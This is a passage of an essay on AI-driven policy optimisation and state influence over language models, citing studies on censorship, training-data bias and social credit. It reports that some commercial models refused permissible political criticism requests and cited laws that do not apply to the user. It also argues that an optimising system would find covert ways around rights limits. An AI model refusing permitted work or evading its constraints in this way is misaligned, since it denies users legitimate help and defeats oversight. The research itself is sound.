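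The researchers chose the planner's goal and tried two: a weighted sum like W, which gave more weight to workers with lower pre-tax incomes, and equality multiplied by productivity. With four workers, the planner scored more than 8 per cent higher than the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known tax formula on the weighted sum, and more than 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2 and 8.6 per cent, and the two goals produced different tax schedules.

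The choice of goal also changed the ranking of the older taxes. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the weighted sum, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the planner raised equality by 47 per cent compared with an economy without taxes, while productivity fell by 11 per cent. Equality times productivity therefore rose by about 31 per cent, but somebody who valued only output would call the result a loss.

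The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one year to another. Zheng and colleagues could not intuitively explain the tax schedules the planner devised, so a real citizen who asked why her rate had gone up might not have received an answer. They wrote that the results were not ready for real policy, and warned that someone could manipulate a later version to increase inequality and shift responsibility onto the AI.

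In the other experiment, the AI company DeepMind used votes to train a planner. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each got the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players.

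The researchers tested the AI's rule on 2,508 new players, who tried it and a rival before voting. It won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares for everyone, and 60.8 per cent against a rule that paid players in proportion to the coins they put in. Against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they gave, it won 54.5 per cent, though it had no reliable lead in the most unequal groups. Like that rule, the AI's rule rewarded people for giving a large fraction of what they had, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It also won 63.3 per cent of the votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour.

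Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal groups, the planner paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Ignoring the minority failed in this game because the majority needed its money. A majority that can do without a minority's contributions has no such reason to protect that minority.

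Koster and colleagues argued that their method spares researchers from choosing a goal for each problem. The players chose between rules, but the researchers had already made a majority vote the goal and coins the subject of the game. In the 100-family country, the farming families get 10 points whether or not the others farm. If they cared even slightly about having neighbours who lived as they did, a vote to make everyone farm would pass by 60 to 40. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggested adding protection for minorities to the objective. They also wrote that their results do not support government by AI.

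*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster et al., 2025) reviews later work. Researchers used the AI Economist to model the balance between public health and employment during the Covid-19 pandemic, and others applied similar methods to labour markets and to platforms such as Uber. Such results are only as reliable as the simulated people in them. The two earlier experiments are good evidence for SPECIFICATION, since changing the goal changed the policy. They hardly test NARROWING, because the simulated workers all wanted income and leisure, and the human players could compete only for coins.

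### Whether welfare and liberty come apart

In modern history, liberty and welfare have often grown together. When women gained the freedom to choose their work, they could live more as they wished, and their countries made better use of their talents. One argument, which draws on essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that this link may not survive very strong optimisation. Two things that usually go together can separate at the extremes. For example, a country's best mathematician is usually good at physics but is seldom its best physicist. Similarly, a Catholic and a utilitarian may run the same soup kitchen, although their ideal worlds would look very different. Carlsmith has pointed out that even a small difference in values can become enormous if somebody pursues one set to the limit.

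On this view, AI may help people who want to maximise welfare more than it helps people who want to protect liberty, because it increases the power to reshape the world toward any measurable goal. Liberty has also been useful to planners because, as Hayek argued, people know things about their own lives that planners cannot collect. If an AI system came to know better than each person what would satisfy her, a government that cared only about welfare would lose its practical reason for letting her choose.

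The example of the 100 families gives this argument some support, but only under certain conditions. When tastes were fixed and families gained nothing from living alike, free choice produced the highest satisfaction, so welfare and liberty did not conflict. They conflicted once the system could create satisfaction by changing what families wanted. They could also conflict if people often chose badly for themselves, as gamblers and smokers may do. If choosing one's own life is part of living well, the system in the last row of the table did not maximise welfare, however satisfied the families were.

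Even a free and happy society could be missing something important, according to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by the philosopher Fin Moorhouse with William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, with great wealth, many cultures and hardly any suffering. They then list mistakes, any one of which might still deprive this world of most of its value. Its people might treat conscious digital beings badly, or misunderstand well-being. Or almost everyone might live the same life, perfected for individual happiness, and diversity might turn out to matter. People might not notice the loss, since they could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be content with much less than was possible.

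Moorhouse and MacAskill explain this fragility by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. In one example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02 because one factor is close to zero. If diversity were that factor, a society of contented farmers would have very little value.

But whether to multiply the scores or average them depends on one's values. Someone who thinks a society's strengths can make up for its weaknesses would average them and call the same future good. The essay's argument also gives planners some support, since if the best futures are rare, a society that never aims for one will probably not reach one. MacAskill still thinks committing to one vision today would be a great mistake, because people know so little about what the best future would be. He would rather aim for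 what he calls viatopia, a condition in which many moral views can flourish and society can still reach a very good future. A government could work toward viatopia without ranking farming above herding.

### Putting diversity into the objective

If optimisation tends to drive out whatever an objective omits, officials could add diversity to the objective. The result would depend heavily on how they measure diversity. Suppose they reward an even spread of families across the three ways of life. The most even spread is 34 families farming, 33 fishing and 33 herding. To reach it, the system must move 26 families out of the farming they prefer, which lowers total satisfaction from 1,000 to 844.

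If they instead reward the survival of each way of life, the system can keep one fishing family and one herding family, move the other 98 to farming and score 991 on the state index. Herding would count as fully preserved, although the last herding family would have no other herders to trade or worship with, or for its children to marry.

Officials could instead count the families who live as they would choose. This comes closer to pluralism. A country where families choose freely would score a perfect 100, but so would one where the system has taught everyone to love farming. An objective that distinguished the two would have to account for how families came by their tastes and which influences were fair. People who disagree about how to live often also disagree about which influences are fair, such as whether a religious school educates children or indoctrinates them.

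*Positive Alignment* proposes that people and communities set the goals of their own AI systems, and warns that treating well-being as a single objective leads to paternalism. A state that followed this advice would have no overall objective, but it would still need rules for resolving conflicts. For example, if farmers and herders want the same river, a rule for sharing it can allow both groups to keep their way of life.

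### Making rights a limit on the objective

Designers can build a right into an optimising system as a penalty or as a limit. Suppose the system loses 5 index points each time it moves a family against its will. Moving a fishing family gains only 3 points, so the system leaves those families alone. Moving a herding family gains 6, so it moves all 15 of them despite the penalty. Korinek and Balwit note that designers can add moral considerations to a welfare function in this way, but have trouble finding the right weights. If the state instead forbids moving any family without its consent, the system can't do so however large the gain. The index then stays at 835, which is 165 points lower than it would be without the right.

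Limits also require less agreement among citizens than a welfare function does. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as partial social preferences, meaning that a society can agree on a few comparisons, such as that saving lives is better than letting people die, without ranking every possible policy. Farmers and herders may never agree on which way of life is better, but they may still agree that nobody should force a family to change. Such a right also protects goods that officials haven't thought of and so would leave out of an objective.

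But a capable system will search for ways around a limit. If it may not move the herders by force, it can close the school near their pasture, delay their permits or teach their children to prefer farming, and every family that leaves will have consented. To protect pluralism, the limit would have to cover some kinds of pressure and persuasion as well as force, without banning schools or public health campaigns.

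Strict limits can also do harm. An absolute right to stay put would stop a government from evacuating a valley before a flood, and most people would want an exception. Officials must then decide when each exception applies, and a ministry that both runs the system and makes those decisions can widen the exceptions until they allow it to move the herders. Courts, newspapers or unions outside the ministry can prevent this only if they can find out what the system is doing and make the ministry stop.

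## How governments put their values into AI systems

In the 100-family example, the state wrote its ranking of farming, fishing and herding directly into an index. Most language models have no such index. Developers train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. They test it, add filters and sell it. A government can act at any of these steps by controlling the training text, placing legal duties on the developer, setting the tests, requiring the filters, or refusing to buy a model it dislikes. Companies make their own choices at the same steps, and some publish the values they want their models to have.

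The effects on the user can differ. Suppose the strike organiser asks a chatbot about a strike that the army broke up thirty years ago. The chatbot could withhold facts by declining to answer or leaving out the deaths. It could tilt her judgement by giving all the facts but calling the strikers reckless. Or it could prescribe a way of life by telling her that a good person does not quarrel with an employer. A ministry with an ideal of society might want all three, but evidence that a chatbot does one of these things does not show that it does the others.

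### Controlling the text that models learn from

A government that controls its newspapers can influence AI without making any rules about it, because models learn from online text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China. Eddie Yang, one of the lead researchers, also ran the earlier test of censorship data from Weibo and Twitter.

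The researchers started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

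Companies rarely publish what they train on, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers gave each model the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that anyone can download and that had learned from relatively little Chinese text. They trained the copies on scripted news, on unscripted news from state-controlled media about the same topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the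 more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000, it answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by saying that China is a democratic country. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered that China is autocratic.

This is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and compared scripted news with other news about the same events. But it probably overstates the effect in commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that text added late in training tends to influence a model more.

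If commercial models had absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English. The answers had been translated into a single language and were unlabelled. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to its government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it about half the time. The researchers then had an AI model judge answers from several systems, and the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer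 sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's rulers more favourably in the local language than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish, or used other measures of press freedom. This is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and people there may write more favourably about their rulers for reasons unrelated to press control.

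By the time the article appeared, the companies had retired most of the models it studied, so the team repeated the work on current ones. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. The newer models had memorised much more of the state-coordinated text. Despite two years of technical progress, every one of them still gave answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

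Governments may have more influence over what AI models learn in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million articles from state media, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web text in Uyghur, so a model that learns Uyghur from the web learns a good part of it from governments.

Evidence that training text tilts models' judgements complicates SPECIFICATION's claim that steering requires a stated goal. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government planned to influence these models, and nobody had to give a model the goal of praising the Chinese Communist Party, because the model's values came from the text. A government can therefore shape an AI system's answers without stating an objective, although it will probably have to state one to get reliable results.

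### China's legal duties and tests

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, harmony, freedom and patriotism. The requirement is in Article 4 of its interim measures on generative AI, which also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can fine or shut down companies that break the rules.

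Developers need a more exact definition of harmony to test a model for it, and a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has supplied one since November 2025. Firms including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with a research institute of the police ministry. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups.

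| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
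| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 |

The requirements cover each stage from a model's training text to its use by the public. Developers sample each source of text before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with a risk from the first four groups. They then filter the text they have collected. When an inspector reads at least 4,000 items, 96 per cent should be acceptable, and when software checks at least a tenth of the data, 98 per cent should be acceptable. If developers use foreign text, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text.

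Before release, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update monthly. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers, before any filtering, must be free of all 31 risks. Once the service is running, software checks what users type, and the company must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly. Models that run on a user's phone or computer need keyword checks too.

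Much of this would be ordinary in other countries. Chinese users benefit from rules against defamation, leaked personal data and ethnic discrimination, and the ban on discrimination by belief protects some differences in how people live. The rules on political risks are harder to defend because they have no clear limits. An accurate account of the Great Leap Forward famine might count as harming the national image. Under the standard, developers should also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception" to make them more accurate, which could penalise a true minority view.

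The standard fits SPECIFICATION closely. To make twelve broad values testable, officials turned them into a list of forbidden content that leaves some of the values out. A model can fail for inciting separatism, but none of the eight risks under "core socialist values" concerns a failure to respect freedom or democracy, two of the twelve values.

It is uncertain how strictly developers follow the standard. The letters GB/T mark it as recommended rather than compulsory, although it supports the compulsory registration. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. But the regulator has used other forms of pressure. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive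 content.

### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations, because a model's answers vary.

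Baichuan's model refused about 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results for accuracy are less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, but the figure for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the range for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. That could be censorship, but models also produce false answers when they have little information on a subject. A Chinese model's answer about internet censorship looks more deliberate, because it left out the "Great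 Firewall" that blocks foreign sites and described the government as creating a clean online space.

Pan and Xu considered several innocent explanations, including that Chinese models refuse because their Chinese training text contains little about these events. If so, refusal rates should depend heavily on the language of the question. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Training text could still be a cause, since a Chinese developer may also choose different English text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compares how models from different regions rate political figures, has similar difficulty separating the effects of training text, language and moderation rules.

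Chinese customers might also want different things from a chatbot, or Chinese developers might have had weaker technology. If either were the reason, the gap should be similar on harmless subjects. Pan and Xu compared the two groups of models on 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that a censored Chinese search engine still covered, and found much smaller differences. This result is their strongest evidence that politics is involved. They also noticed that ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. But it came out of a university project, which might explain its fewer refusals equally well.

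The study is observational, and Pan and Xu say it does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so DeepSeek's is the only recent Chinese model in the comparison. But their method may miss some censorship, because they counted a reply as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They also reached the models through programming interfaces, whereas in the public version of Ernie Bot, some questions ended the conversation and erased it from the user's history.

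Refusals could become a poorer measure of censorship as developers adopt the national standard, because the standard also limits refusals. Developers must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image and history. A model that refused all of these would fail, but so would one whose answers too often harmed the national image. The easiest way to pass both tests is to answer with the official view, and a researcher who counted only refusals would then record less censorship.

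One current model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fits this prediction. When Messing compared nine recent models, it gave the answers most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In a spot check of its English answers, he found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This suggests that later studies should examine what models say as well as how often they refuse, although one model and a spot check cannot establish a trend.

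### How these values spread to other countries

DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company in Brazil or Kenya can build a tutoring program or travel guide on such a model without telling its customers where the model came from. Pan and Xu warn that censorship could spread through such products, and cite geologists' concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen model. Censorship may also appear where users don't expect it. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

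Which values spread with a model depends on how the developer put them in. A foreign company that downloads the weights gets any bias from training, but not a keyword filter that runs on the developer's servers. It can train the model further to stop it refusing, but will have more trouble correcting omissions it does not know about. So far this is mostly an argument about what could happen, since Pan and Xu did not measure how often applications abroad pass censorship on to their users.

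Restrictive laws also seem to influence models from countries that do not have them. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten commercial models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, compared with 14 per cent for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, although those laws did not apply to a user in Australia.

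Developers can avoid this behaviour, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Osmonbekov notes that the test does not show Beijing manipulated the American companies. The models may have learned to treat anything illegal somewhere as risky everywhere, in which case the strictest governments would set limits for people they do not govern.

### The American rules on buying AI

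A government can also influence models as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which orders federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and does not correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

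Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised similar errors. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A calmer argument for the order is that citizens of every party pay for the government's software, so it should not promote a doctrine many of them reject. Rawls's view of political power partly supports this argument.

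The main argument against the order is based on its wording. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology but names no doctrine from the political right. Under DEI it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists use evidence to debate whether, and to what extent, these exist. If someone asks an agency's chatbot why two groups have different incomes, a developer has to guess whether an answer that mentions discrimination is truthful or ideological. A rule that requires neutrality therefore still needs someone to decide what counts as neutral, as SPECIFICATION would predict.

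Later guidance applied the principles mainly by having agencies request documents from sellers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office, repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It tells agencies to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance sets no pass mark and lists no forbidden subjects. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

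In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, wrote the principles into a draft contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to them and to other terms (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency then dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asked for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual (Will, October 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But it kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. A company that doesn't know what officials will count as ideological has a reason to avoid anything they might dislike.

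The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and provides standard contract language. These documents show what the government asks of sellers, but not whether any model's answers have changed.

The American and Chinese rules both use official definitions to judge political content, but they differ greatly in reach.

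| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative AI services offered to the public | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Political test | A list of forbidden content, with question banks and pass marks | Truthfulness and neutrality, judged largely from sellers' documents |
| Consequence of failing | No public release, fines or closure | Loss of a federal contract and some of the costs of ending it |

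An American company that rejects the order can still sell its model to customers other than the federal government, while a Chinese company has no such alternative within China. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate private models. The distinction between the two countries is weaker in practice if developers sell the same model to the government and the public, because a change made to win a federal contract could reach every user. Even so, Americans can choose a rival model from a company that has no interest in federal work.

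### From political answers to a way of life

There is good evidence that states influence language models' political answers. Pan and Xu found facts missing from Chinese models, and Waight and colleagues found that models' judgements were tilted in the languages of many countries. Neither team asked a model whether to marry, how to raise a child or what to live for, so their results do not show that any government has used language models to prescribe a way of life. China's standard comes closest to doing so, with its rule that services for children actively display content that benefits their physical and mental health. Parents in many countries would welcome that rule, but its effect depends on what officials think is good for a child.

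Limits on political answers still matter for pluralism in the sense of freedom to argue for one's view. Liu Xiaobo called for an end to one-party rule in China. If a chatbot tells a student that he was a Japanese scientist, she will not come across his argument and so cannot accept or reject it. She can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, but she may not notice this when the answer is fluent and one-sided. Neither team measured how many people change their minds as a result.

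A government that wanted to prescribe a way of life could use many of the same methods. Chinese developers already update their test questions every month, and officials could ask them to add questions that test whether models encourage early marriage or discourage religious vows.

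## What China's social credit systems score and punish

In China's social credit programmes, officials write down what they want citizens to do, record their conduct, and reward or penalise them based on the record. The programmes therefore test NARROWING more directly than the rules on chatbots, which apply to what machines write.

The Chinese government does not give each citizen a single score that decides whether she can board a train or get a loan, though many people outside China believe it does. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found that the original plan did not include such a score. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum points out that no high-level Chinese document on social credit mentions a score (Daum, in *Untrustworthy*). Even companies had no unified total score in April 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

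Chinese sources have sometimes added to the confusion. When Americans joined the Chinese app RedNote in early 2025, many asked whether China tracks its citizens' behaviour and gives them a score that affects what they can buy. *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, answered "yes", but then described shared records of legal compliance, a court blacklist and a commercial rating.

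### Four separate systems

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, divides social credit into blacklists, a state register of financial credit, commercial scores and city schemes. These have different owners and purposes, and most use little AI.

Courts and government agencies publish the blacklists, which name people and companies that have seriously broken the law. The best known is the courts' list of people who refuse to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on this list may be unable to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or stay in expensive hotels. In 28 model cities that MERICS examined, the authorities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, about 0.5 per cent of the cities' population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for people who could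 afford to pay their debts or fines but had not.

A blacklisting can have effects far from the original offence. Daum gives the example of a company that sells tainted food and then has trouble getting permission to trade securities. Defenders have a reasonable case for this, because fraudsters could once move to another province and start again. But officials have also used blacklists for much less serious conduct. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. Some public schools turned away children whose parents were on the debtors' list.

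People, not algorithms, decide who goes on these lists. MERICS found officials sharing records through Excel worksheets, and only 10 to 25 per cent of records on various industry blacklists reached the central databases. China's law on administrative penalties, revised in 2021, also indicates that a human should evaluate digitally collected evidence.

The state financial register helps lenders judge whether a borrower will repay. Daum compares it to credit reporting in many other countries and describes no role for AI in it.

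Commercial scores rely much more on algorithms. Sesame Credit, run by an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, rates its users between 350 and 950 according to their credit history, habits, personal information and social networks. A high score can get a user a hotel room without a deposit or faster loan approval. Sesame Credit is so widespread that people often mistake it for the government's system, although the government decided to keep technology companies out of official social credit.

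The city schemes come closest to the popular picture of social credit, since they give residents points for good and bad conduct. SCCEI counts 19 such schemes among about 330 Chinese cities. Many residents ignore them. By around 2020, only about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen and 15 per cent in Hangzhou had activated their accounts, according to MERICS. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* reports that few people on the streets of Rongcheng, in Shandong province, had heard of their score, though the city had promoted its scheme for seven years.

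In a nearby village, the South China Morning Post followed a 52-year-old woman who walked around each day with a pen and paper, recording her neighbours' good deeds. One man earned two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. Another earned 30 for donating a television to the village meeting room, and two villagers got ten each for having a son in the army in Tibet.

MERICS concluded that social credit was the least digitised of China's monitoring projects. The schemes therefore hardly test what AI can do. They are better evidence of what officials choose to reward and punish when they can score almost anything.

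### Points and penalties in Meritown

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas examined one city's choices in *Trusting by Numbers* (2024), the study that SCCEI summarises. They use the pseudonym Meritown for the city, which has a million people and is in northeast China. Its scheme covers a wider range of conduct than any other in the country. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed the city's 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022.

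Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is a grade A. The rulebook has 124 rules that add points and 265 that deduct them. A person's total score places them in one of eight grades, from AAA to D. People with the top grade get benefits such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those with a D. Traffic police, banks and other institutions supply some of the data, and village and neighbourhood committee staff report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal online against a score. The office in charge answers to the local Communist Party secretary and the mayor.

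| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping to control the pandemic | +100 |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 |
| Volunteering for 10 hours | +2 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a public school | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

Suppose a man with 1,000 points abuses his wife, and his score falls to 950. He then volunteers for 300 hours, about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and gains 50 points:

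1,000 − 50 + 50 = 1,000

His score is now the same as a neighbour's who did neither. At the usual rate of 2 points for 10 hours, he would need only 250 hours to make up the loss. If he had helped to control the pandemic, the reward would have been twice the penalty for the abuse.

Points gained offset points lost only within the score. A court could still convict him, and Daum notes that the legal penalty for an offence usually matters more than the lost points. Courts also consider intent and circumstances, which a fixed number of points cannot reflect. Meritown's rulebook puts cruelty, generosity and business failure on a single scale, and Berlin objected to treating moral questions this way. SCCEI reports that Meritown often defines its offences vaguely, which makes it harder for residents to look up how many points they would lose for an act.

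Officials lower a person's grade immediately for 71 severe offences. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B. Political offences are the largest group of these, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for economic offences and 10 per cent for moral ones. According to SCCEI, 67 per cent of the political offences involve petitioning the local government with a complaint. If that figure covers only the severe offences, about 12 of the 71 concern petitioning.

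Chinese law allows people to petition the government, though local officials often discourage it. A city that punishes petitioners makes it harder for people to argue for how they think it should be run.

### Moral rules that no legislature made

Existing laws and regulations already covered 66 per cent of the offences for which Meritown deducts points, and 83 per cent of the severe ones. Here the score mainly adds a further consequence for breaking an existing rule. That can still do harm if the rule is unjust, as Daum points out, but the scoring system is then not the main problem.

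The other third of the offences, about 90 rules, extended the local government's authority into moral and social matters that the law had not covered, so officials were setting values as well as enforcing them. They could also change those values quickly. They added more rewards for volunteering when the city ran a campaign to promote it, and they rapidly added new rewards and penalties during the pandemic. A legislature would usually have had to publish a draft and vote on it before making similar rules.

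Some of the rules are not ideological. Government staff lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, penalties that many residents would probably welcome. The rewards show more clearly what kind of citizen officials wanted. Liu and Rona-Tas sorted them into donations, volunteering, work for the government, public honours and reporting problems. The strike organiser in the ministry of harmony example could earn points by volunteering at a clinic, but organising a march fits none of these categories.

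The scheme also treats groups differently. Rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties but get only 6 per cent of the opportunities for reward, while urban residents face 12 per cent of the penalties and get 48 per cent of the opportunities. These shares probably refer to rules written for particular groups, since two-thirds of all penalties apply to everyone. Government employees have more ways to earn points than ordinary citizens but are also watched more closely. Public servants must earn extra points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them.

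Meritown scored every adult, had the police monitor people with the lowest grade, and deducted points for conduct that no law covered. This conflicts with two common reassurances about city schemes. MERICS described them as voluntary, with no penalty beyond the loss of minor rewards, and Daum wrote that people lose points only for breaking legal obligations. But Meritown had the country's broadest scheme, so it is a poor guide to other cities.

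### National rules since 2025

The central government has since tried to restrain local scoring without ending it. *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), guidelines that the Party and the State Council issued jointly that March, lets local governments evaluate individuals and consider the results when offering rewards. It forbids them to include information that is private or unrelated to credit. Any measure that reduces people's rights or adds to their obligations must be based on a national law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation.

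If officials follow these guidelines, a city can still give volunteers cheaper heating, but it can't penalise people on the basis of its own rulebook alone. A local regulation is enough to authorise penalties, however, so a province or large city that passed one could keep many of its penalties. "Credit" can also still cover much more than debt, since the guidelines call for social credit to become part of every aspect of economic and social development.

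Other recent rules are mainly about companies. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes the rules on credit repair, the procedure for removing a bad record, which took effect on 1 April 2026. They divide records into three levels:

- Serious records, such as those for very large fines or repeated violations, stay public for one to three years.
- General records, such as those for large fines, stay public for three months to a year.
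- Minor records, such as those for warnings, stay public for up to three months, or never appear at all.

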